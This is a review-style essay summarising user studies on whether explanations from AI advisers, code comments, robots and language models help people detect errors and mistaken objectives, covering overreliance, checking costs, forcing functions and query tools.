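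A comment on the faulty version might read (the wording is invented): "Checks that the result is the sorted list of values from the first list that are also in the second and occur once in the result." This comment is accurate but as easy to misread as the code. An under-specified comment might say only that the result contains the sorted values common to both lists. This omits the condition that the assertion handles badly, and it fits the function's description better than the assertion does. A programmer who compares the comment with the description will find that they agree, which may be how poor comments raise confidence.

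Kaufman and Murali also asked ten other programmers to think aloud while judging assertions for five functions, all with exact comments. In 31 of the 50 responses, the programmer read the English text first and then checked the code against it. Programmers often looked for the part of the assertion that matched each requirement. This works well when a faulty assertion leaves something out. In the main experiment, 75% of programmers caught one that omitted the requirement that some numbers be integers. But the faulty assertion about the two lists has a phrase for every requirement, so programmers using this method would find nothing missing.

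A test case like the one above would expose it, but people mostly looked for failing cases after they had become suspicious. Of the 29 responses that called an assertion faulty, 18 used a failing case, and in 14 of those it confirmed an earlier impression. Intuition was unreliable. Seven of the 12 responses that involved it were wrong, and there were only 11 wrong responses in total.

Response times also fit this account. In the main experiment, programmers took an average of 123 seconds when they caught a faulty assertion and 97 seconds when they wrongly accepted one.

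Programmers leaned towards approval on average, but not for every function. For one that matches parentheses, they seem to have distrusted both assertions, since 82% rejected the faulty one and only 18% accepted the correct one.

### A driving assistant that gives bad reasons

Researchers at Georgia Tech have studied whether people act on bad advice, which goes further than approving a bad assertion. Their measure, inappropriate compliance, is the share of an assistant's wrong suggestions that people follow.

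In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2025), 30 people directed a simulated self-driving car through a city with hidden roadblocks. At each junction, an assistant suggested a direction and gave its reason as a sentence, a decision tree or a picture with parts highlighted. About 30% of the time, it suggested the opposite of the best direction and gave an irrelevant reason, such as "because the president's motorcade is in town". The researchers had warned participants that such reasons meant the advice was wrong.

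People followed significantly less of the wrong advice when the explanation was a sentence than when it was a picture (p = 0.002), probably because a sentence names the irrelevant factor, whereas a highlighted patch of sky is easy to overlook. Decision trees took longer to read, but people made fewer consecutive mistakes with them than with either other format. Individuals differed from these averages. Tambwekar, Silva and Gombolay (2023), in *The Design and Preliminary Results of a User Study*, found that more than a quarter of 17 people doing the same task performed best with something other than sentences.

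The format people liked did not reliably help them. In a second study, Silva and colleagues tested an assistant that chose formats based on each person's stated preferences. People followed more wrong advice from it than from an assistant that also considered their past mistakes (p = 0.02). Only 12 people made this comparison, but it is a reason to be cautious about choosing explanations by popularity.

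Some participants recognised a bad explanation but followed the advice anyway. This tended to happen when the advice matched what they already wanted to do. If the goal was just to the left, they would turn left and hope that "this time it will be right". Inappropriate compliance therefore includes two kinds of failure, not noticing a mistake and noticing it but not acting on it, and a better explanation may do little about the second.

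The driving studies can't show whether explanations made people follow more bad advice, because every participant got explanations. In this task, explanations probably helped people reject bad advice, since they contained the main clue that it was wrong. But that clue was planted and participants had learned to look for it, whereas an agent that has learned the wrong norm will usually give a reason that sounds relevant.

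*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2022), an earlier experiment by several of the same researchers, did include a group without explanations. Seven other groups each got a different kind of explanation. The 286 participants answered multiple-choice questions about imaginary people's preferences and plans, with advice from a virtual robot. In the main part, the advice was wrong on 5 of the 14 questions, and any explanation given with the wrong advice supported the wrong answer.

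Trust, accuracy and acceptance of advice, whether right or wrong, did not differ significantly between the groups. Average trust was 63.1 without explanations and ranged from 60.5 to 66.2 with them. Each group had only about 36 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of half a standard deviation. Still, the results show no sign that explanations generally make people trust or obey a faulty adviser.

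The comparison between randomly assigned groups, which tests whether explanations create trust, showed no effect. Participants who rated the robot as easier to understand did trust it more (a correlation of 0.56), but this correlation compares people with different opinions of the robot, so it doesn't show that explanations caused the trust.

### Language models that defend their answers

Language models usually add supporting details when they answer factual questions. This kind of explanation is close to a justification, because it gives reasons to believe the answer and need not describe how the model reached it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested how it affects people's judgement.

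In a preliminary study, 16 people used ChatGPT to answer questions. Its first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and in nine of these the participant ended up agreeing with it. Average confidence was 6.15 out of 7 in those nine cases and 5.97 when participants agreed with a right answer. Participants were overconfident in the wrong answers, but the study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the explanations were responsible.

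In the main experiment, 308 people each answered eight questions, each with two possible answers, with help from a fictional model called Theta that was wrong half the time. Some of Theta's responses gave only the answer, while others added an explanation, links to sources or both. Participants weren't told whether their answers were right.

| Response | Agreed with a wrong answer | Agreed with a right answer | Confidence after a wrong answer (1 to 7) | Confidence after a right answer (1 to 7) |
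|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 78% | 67% | 4.92 | 4.55 |
| With explanation | 83% | 78% | 5.47 | 5.26 |
| With sources | 68% | 73% | 5.43 | 5.50 |
| With both | 77% | 80% | 5.61 | 5.83 |

Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so people agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones when they saw only the answer. Adding an explanation made people agree more with both. If rejecting a wrong answer counts as a detection and rejecting a right one as a false alarm, sensitivity barely changed (from −0.3 to −0.2), while the bias towards acceptance rose from 0.6 to 0.9.

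The best evidence that explanations can raise confidence in mistakes comes from the cases where Theta was wrong. In those cases, the explanation raised people's confidence by about half a point, while the share who got the question right fell from 22% to 17%. Because more than four-fifths of those final answers were wrong, the rise in confidence almost certainly extended to wrong answers. Bansal and others reported a similar pattern with older AI advisers in 2021, when explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct.

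Sources, by contrast, lowered agreement with wrong answers from 78% to 68% and raised agreement with right ones. Most people never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people got the answer right 37% of the time if they opened a link, compared with 24% if they had links but didn't open any. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with, and the sources were mostly accurate, which users can't take for granted. Even with sources, confidence after a wrong answer rose by about as much as it did with an explanation, although most people were still wrong.

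An explanation can also reveal an error by contradicting itself. Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers did this. One stated that more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, then gave figures of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 70% of wrong answers when the explanation was inconsistent and 83% when it was consistent. The researchers had not planted these contradictions, so part of the gap may be due to the three questions involved. Noticing an error this way also depended on the model making a second, more visible error.

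The delivery robot is still the clearest case of an explanation reducing overreliance. Its explanations gave people figures to compare with their own priorities, while Theta's mostly gave them reasons to agree.

### Average effects on accuracy

If explanations make people accept more advice, whether it is right or wrong, their average effect on accuracy depends on how often the advice is right. Average accuracy can therefore rise even as people catch fewer of the model's errors. For example, if Kim and colleagues' percentages applied to a model that was right 90% of the time, adding explanations would raise the share of questions people got right from 63% to 72%, but lower the share of the model's errors they caught from 22% to 17%.

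Reviews of AI-assisted decisions mostly combine results on overall accuracy. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023, measuring effects with Hedges' g, which is Cohen's d corrected for small samples. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Explanations from the AI made no significant difference. However, the experiments with explanations were compared to other experiments without them, so differences between the tasks could hide a real effect.

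Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, made the comparison more directly by pooling experiments in which some people got AI advice alone and others got the same kind of advice with explanations. Across 7,706 participants, adding explanations improved accuracy by only 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16), which means an average person with explanations would do better than about 54% of people without them. The improvement was 0.28 standard deviations in studies at high risk of bias, for example because they described their random assignment poorly, but only 0.05, and not significant, in studies at low risk.

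So explanations usually have close to zero effect on overall accuracy. Haag's analysis doesn't cover confidence. An average near zero could mean that explanations had no influence, or that gains when the advice was right cancelled out losses when it was wrong, and the analysis doesn't show which. It also leaves out experiments in which people predicted what a model would do, so it provides little evidence on whether explanations help people understand an agent's goal.

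One possible reason for these disappointing averages is that participants seldom learn when they have made a mistake. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, went back to the 74 papers that Vaccaro and colleagues had used and found that only ten included conditions in which people saw the correct answer after each case. They then compared how well people and AI did together with how well the better of the two did alone:

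- With explanations but no feedback, the combination did worse (g = −0.31, with a 95% credible interval from −0.48 to −0.11).
- With explanations and feedback, it tended to do better (g = 0.30, from −0.18 to 0.48).

Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. This fits the idea that people can use feedback to learn which explanations to trust. But only 24 of the effects came from conditions with both explanations and feedback, and no experiment in the set varied feedback while keeping everything else the same, so other differences between the studies may be responsible. Silva and colleagues' experiment with the virtual robot also counts somewhat against the idea, since participants saw the correct answer after every question and explanations still didn't improve their accuracy.

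Even if feedback works, it may be hard to provide for learned goals and norms. A person can find out at once whether a quiz answer was right, but someone who approves a robot's norm may learn that it was wrong only when the robot meets an unusual situation, perhaps months later.

### How often it happens

To show an unwarranted rise in confidence or trust, an experiment needs a group without explanations, some cases where the AI is wrong, and measures of accuracy and of either confidence or trust. The table shows which of 13 closely relevant experiments meet these requirements.

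| Experiment | Group without explanations? | Mistaken cases? | Effect on accuracy | Effect on confidence or trust | Able to show an unwarranted rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman and Murali | Yes | Yes | No significant benefit | Rose with under-specified comments | Yes |
| Kim and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Rose for right answers, fell for wrong ones | Rose for both | Yes |
| Silva and colleagues, virtual robot | Yes | Yes | No significant change | No significant change | Yes |
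| Sukkerd and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Rose (44% to 75% on misaligned plans) | Rose | Yes |
| Singh and colleagues | Yes | Yes, every agent failed | Rose (27% to 65%) | Trust rose | Yes |
| Silva and colleagues, driving | No | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | No |
| Towers and colleagues | No | One perverse goal | Unknown | Unknown | No |
| Siu and colleagues | No | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | No |
| Hurley and colleagues | No | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | No |
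| Merker and colleagues, demonstrations | Yes | Yes | Corrections improved | Participants gave no verdicts | No |
| Kasenberg and colleagues | No | No | Not tested | Trust rose with clearer wording | No |
| Webb and colleagues | Yes | No | Not tested | Trust recovered further | No |
| Nair and Anish | No, same people before and after | Not reported | Not tested | Confidence rose | No |

Five of the 13 studies could have shown an unwarranted rise in confidence, and two did. Kim and colleagues found one for explanations in general, while Kaufman and Murali found one for only one of the four kinds of comment they tested. In Sukkerd and colleagues' experiment, confidence and accuracy rose together, so most of the extra confidence was probably deserved. Silva and colleagues found no significant change in confidence or accuracy.

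Singh and colleagues' experiment is harder to classify because it isn't clear whether people were rating the explanations or the agents. If they were rating the agents, the result would be a third unwarranted rise in confidence.

Two experiments out of five are too few to show how often explanations mislead people. Even if the five were a random sample of all such experiments, the true share could be anywhere from about 5% to 85%. They were instead chosen for their relevance to mistaken agents, rules and advice, and another selection could give a different count. The researchers in each experiment also decided how often the cases would be wrong, how good the explanations would be and who would read them. The count gives equal weight to experiments that differ in these ways, such as one with a poor comment on a line of code and one with a robot's account of its alternatives.

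## Features of explanations and tasks that help people find errors

The delivery robot's explanations helped people catch mistakes, but code comments and language models' explanations mostly didn't. One possible reason is that people check an agent only when checking seems worth the effort. If so, an explanation would help when it made checking much easier, and do little when checking stayed just as hard.

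### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, proposed this hypothesis and tested it with mazes. Someone who gets advice from an AI can accept it, which takes almost no effort, or check it, either by doing the task herself or by going through the explanation. In a simplified version of their reasoning, checking is worthwhile if

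effort of checking < chance that the AI is wrong × cost of accepting a wrong answer

Suppose a person earns 50 cents for each correct maze answer and the AI is wrong 20% of the time. Accepting every answer costs her an average of 10 cents per maze, so she should check if the effort is worth less than 10 cents to her. If solving a maze herself takes 30 cents' worth of effort and following a path highlighted by the explanation takes 3 cents' worth, the explanation makes checking worthwhile. If the maze is so easy that solving it takes only 3 cents' worth of effort, she would check with or without the explanation.

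Five experiments with 731 people in total used mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested an exit for each maze and was right about 80% of the time. The usual explanation highlighted the AI's path, which went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

- In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions. The researchers had expected it to help in the medium ones.
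- In large mazes (50 by 50 squares), people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong suggestions. The published estimate of 1.74 appears to be in log odds, which would mean that the path divided the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion by nearly 6.
- Written directions ("left, up, right") were harder to follow, and people who got them accepted wrong suggestions about as often as people with no explanation.
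- When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, though only 15 people saw this version and each met just three wrong suggestions.
- Raising the reward from 1 cent to 50 cents per maze also reduced overreliance.

This is good evidence that people respond to how much effort checking takes. But mazes suit the hypothesis unusually well, because a path through a wall is plainly wrong and an unbroken path proves that the exit is right. A mistaken objective doesn't produce visible errors like these. The coffee robot's path past the laptop is the best one under its learned weights, so an accurate explanation of it shows nothing wrong with the path. The maze experiments therefore support the comparison step, but participants compared the path with walls on the screen rather than with what they themselves wanted.

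The hypothesis also fits some earlier results. With the delivery robot's contrastive explanations, people could do a little arithmetic instead of searching for other routes. Translating the capture-the-flag rules into English did not make the hardest part, searching for a losing path, any easier. But a hypothesis is easy to fit to results that are already known, and none of these experiments compared the effort of checking with the effort of trusting.

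Later work suggests that making checking possible isn't enough. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who could fact-check a chatbot's answers still relied on it too much. Some didn't check at all, and others asked the same chatbot to confirm its answers. Participants also agreed more often with a warm chatbot, specifically when it was wrong. An explanation can even replace the check it is meant to support. In *The Performance--Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization* (2026), which concerns warnings about possible errors in AI-written answers, some participants reported that explanations let them answer immediately. This saves effort, but an explanation helps people find errors only if they use it to decide what to check.

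### Laying out the reasoning

An explanation can also make checking easier by showing each step of an argument clearly. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested this with school mathematics in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*. One problem is to find the area in square feet of a bathroom that is 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long. The width is 60 inches, or 5 feet, and the length is 10 feet, so the area is 50 square feet. Someone checking a faulty solution might have to notice that 60 inches was converted to 6 feet.

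The researchers analysed results from 125 undergraduates, each randomly assigned to one of four formats. One was ordinary text. The other three presented the reasoning as short blocks of text, lines of simplified code, or a diagram with arrows between quantities. These three also let students move through the solution at their own pace, showed a summary of the problem beside it, and used a consistent colour for each quantity. Each student judged ten solutions, nine of which contained a planted error, and had to name the faulty step in any solution they called wrong.

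| Format | Correct verdicts | Faulty step identified | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Interactive diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

The verdicts are weak evidence. Each person saw only one solution without an error, so someone who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, more than any of the groups, and the study could hardly measure false alarms. The middle column, which shows how often people picked the faulty step, is much better evidence, because the solutions had four to seven steps and a random guess would be right at most a quarter of the time. All three interactive formats did significantly better than ordinary text on this measure. Their verdict scores did not differ significantly from each other.

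The differences in time between pairs of formats were not significant. The paper reports the same overall test statistic for verdicts, faulty steps and time, which is probably a mistake, so the pairwise comparisons are safer to rely on. The interactive formats changed several things at once, so the study can't show whether the colours, the summary or the step-by-step display caused their effect.

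Format mattered in Zhou and colleagues' study but made no significant difference when Siu and colleagues' participants checked formal rules. This is probably because every arithmetic error was on the page in Zhou and colleagues' study, whereas the losing paths in Siu and colleagues' study were not. Zhou and colleagues' results are therefore evidence that a better layout helps people understand reasoning and check whether one step follows from another. They did not test whether it helps people notice a mistaken objective, which an agent can have even when its reasoning is valid.

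### Asking to see particular behaviour

Someone who suspects a problem needs to see the situations where it would show up. ASQ-IT, the system that Amitai and colleagues built, lets her choose them. She uses menus to say how a clip should begin and end, and what should change or stay the same in between. For example, she might ask for clips where a driving agent starts in lane 1 behind another car and finishes in lane 4. The system turns her choices into a temporal logic formula, searches recordings of the agent and plays the clips that match.

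Members of the public with no training in logic mostly understood these queries. About 90% of their wrong answers came from confusing "behind" with "in front of", or from misunderstanding or ignoring the condition on the middle of the clip. The second mistake matters more for norms, because a rule such as "never pass the laptop" applies to everything that happens between the start and the end. This first study tested only whether people understood the queries, not whether the queries helped them find faults.

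A second study did plant a fault. The agent drove normally until it was in lane 2 and directly above another car on the screen, and from then on it tried to crash. Thirteen graduate students who had taken a course in AI or machine learning watched two clips of this, guessed what had triggered the change, and then investigated. Eight used ASQ-IT, and the other five watched clips that an algorithm had picked out as important.

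| | ASQ-IT (8 people) | Preselected clips (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score for first guess (out of 3) | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Average score for final answer (out of 3) | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| People who finally named the exact trigger | 4 | 1 |

People who used ASQ-IT improved while those with preselected clips got worse, but with 13 people this is only suggestive. The group with preselected clips also started with much better guesses, so it had less room to improve. The participants' behavior is more informative than their scores. ASQ-IT users could look for evidence against their own ideas. One user who suspected that the trigger was being above another car in lane 2 also asked for clips of the agent above a car in other lanes. Three of the five people with preselected clips gave up the correct answer for a vaguer one, and one complained that the lack of variety made it "hard to refute hypotheses".

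This is closer to a mistaken objective than a maze or an arithmetic problem is, because the faulty agent pursued a goal nobody wanted. But participants knew that the agent was faulty, and the researchers had told them it was trying to crash. The study therefore tested whether people could work out when the bad behaviour occurs, which helps with diagnosis, but it didn't test whether they would notice the behaviour unprompted.

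ASQ-IT also limits users to the terms that an expert has put in its menus. The driving version allowed 30,000 different queries, but participants also wanted to ask about speed and distance, which its menus left out. The coffee robot's owner could use ASQ-IT to see the robot carrying a cup near a laptop only if the menus mentioned laptops and the recordings included one.

### Asking questions in conversation

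Language models could remove the need for menus by letting people ask questions in their own words. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a task in which people planned a family's afternoon. There wasn't time for every activity. In a simple case, a parent can't both cook dinner and take the children to a match. Each activity was worth points, and participants chose which ones to insist on. A planning program then checked whether those activities could all be done together, and participants could ask it why an activity was missing or what they would have to give up to include it.

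Of the 131 participants, 65 chose questions from a fixed list and got template answers. The other 66 typed questions or picked from suggestions, and a language model put the program's answers into ordinary English. The main task had 19 possible activities and a maximum score of 27.

The average score was 20.8 with conversation and 20.5 with templates. Given the spread of scores, the true difference could be anywhere from about 1 point in favour of templates to 2 points in favour of conversation. Participants still rated the conversational explanations significantly more helpful. Those who asked the language model more questions tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.33), but keener participants probably both ask more questions and work harder on their plans.

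Conversation may still be worthwhile because people like it, but the language model adds a new source of error. It interpreted 91 of 100 sampled questions correctly, and the researchers did not measure whether its summaries of the program's answers were accurate. They also did not include a group without explanations, because an earlier study had found that this kind of explanation helped.

Explanations of this kind help people work out the consequences of their choices. The study did not test whether such explanations help people find mistakes, because the planning program was sound and participants had chosen the goals themselves. Someone could use the same questions, such as "Why didn't you take the detour?", to probe a learned objective, but participants did not have to do that.

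### Making people think first

A designer can change the task, rather than improve the explanation, so that people have to think before they accept an answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such measures, called cognitive forcing functions. In one, people had to click a button to see the AI's suggestion. In another, they made their own decision first and could then revise it. In the third, they had to wait 30 seconds.

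The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had failed to recognise the right ingredient, so its explanation listed only the others and suggested replacing one of them.

| Picking the ingredient to replace | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with explanation and forcing |
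|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing helped people resist wrong advice, but they still did much worse on the meals where the advice was wrong than people who had no AI. Forcing also didn't improve overall accuracy. The published averages imply that people with forcing got about 67% of the other meals right, compared with 72% for people with ordinary explanations, so they lost some of the benefit of good advice. That trade-off could be reasonable if missing a mistake is much worse than objecting needlessly.

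*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) is less favourable to forcing measures, summarising earlier research as showing that they reduce overreliance without making people better at deciding when to rely on an AI. It proposes scoring justifications by whether they help people tell right answers from wrong ones, and concludes that improving this score requires relevant information from outside the model. This is consistent with Kim and colleagues' experiment, in which sources helped.

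Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than ordinary explanations (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5), but did not find the task more difficult. They liked and trusted the forcing designs slightly less, though not significantly so. Across the designs, people who liked or trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. When success meant choosing both the right ingredient and the best replacement, forcing significantly improved performance only among people who enjoy effortful thinking.

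The AI's mistakes in this study resemble the coffee robot's because both explanations leave out what matters most. Nearly half of the people who saw only the photograph found the ingredient that the AI had missed, compared with 8% of those who also saw an explanation that omitted it. This suggests that it could help to ask the robot's owner to draw her own path, or list what she cares about, before she sees the robot's account. This step would help her compare and act, but Buçinca and colleagues tested it on recognition errors, not mistaken objectives. They also found no significant differences between the three forcing designs, so deciding first may be no better than waiting.

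### Practice in correcting mistakes

Teachers sometimes show pupils a wrong solution and ask what is wrong with it. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, a thesis posted online in August 2026, tried this as a way of teaching people how a robot behaves. The 39 participants watched two simulated robots move around grids. One was a taxi robot that lost points for every step and more for driving through mud. The display showed the mud as coloured squares so that people couldn't rely on common sense.

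Between demonstrations, participants took practice tests in one of three forms:

- The prediction group (14 people) drew the path they expected the robot to take.
- The self-explanation group (13 people) drew the path and explained their reasoning.
- The error group (12 people) saw a wrong path, explained what was wrong with it, and then drew and explained the right one.

The wrong paths were common mistakes from an earlier study, such as cutting through mud when the robot would go around it. Everyone then predicted the robots' paths on new grids, and 30 people did so again a day or so later.

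The results supported none of Narayan's six hypotheses. The groups did not differ significantly on either test, in how much they felt they had learned, or in how taxing they found it. Between the two tests, the self-explanation and error groups improved slightly and the prediction group got slightly worse, but these differences were not significant either (p = 0.59 for the number of correct paths). Narayan takes them as a sign that the first two groups retained more, though the delayed test included only 8 to 12 people per group. Narayan estimates that a proper test would need at least 20 people per group and perhaps 40.

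People who reasoned about what each feature was worth to the robot did better than most of those who copied earlier demonstrations or just restated the task. The people who reasoned this way may already have been better at this kind of problem, so it isn't clear that teaching others to do it would help.

The training was meant to help people understand and predict the robot's behaviour. The error group did not have to detect errors, because the researchers told them that the path was wrong, meaning that the robot would not take it. To act as a safeguard, a person has to recognise when the robot does take a path that it shouldn't. Practice on robots with known bad objectives might teach this, but Narayan's experiment did not include any.

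### Edge cases and rival rules

If the hardest part of checking a rule is thinking of cases where it gives bad results, software could find candidate cases and show them to people. In the small capture-the-flag game, it could display the route that passes directly beneath the red robot and ask the blue robot's owner whether this is acceptable. The owner would then only have to recognise a loss instead of searching for one. None of the experiments covered here tested such a display with people. Amitai and colleagues cite a 2020 method by Alamdari and others that searches for an agent's corner cases, but describe it as laborious and hard to scale.

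A related proposal is to have people choose between rival rules. Suppose the blue robot can't tell whether it should stay out of the top row or the top two rows. Both rules allow the straight path along the bottom, so approving that path doesn't show which rule is right. Only the first rule allows the route through row 2, so the owner could show which is right by approving or rejecting that route. This might also reduce affirmation bias, because a person choosing between two rules can't simply say yes.

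Roy and Huang's system asks this kind of question, but a simulated user answered it. In the closest evidence from people, a study by Muslimani and colleagues, practitioners often picked the worse of two reward functions when they had no alignment score. They might have done better if shown a path on which the two functions disagreed.

Both proposals leave the software to choose which behaviours to show people, which is the hardest choice, because a real robot has too many possible behaviours for anyone to review. Comparing candidate rules narrows the selection, but only to cases where the rules differ. If every candidate rule for the coffee robot gives the laptop a weight of zero, no comparison between them will test whether the laptop matters.
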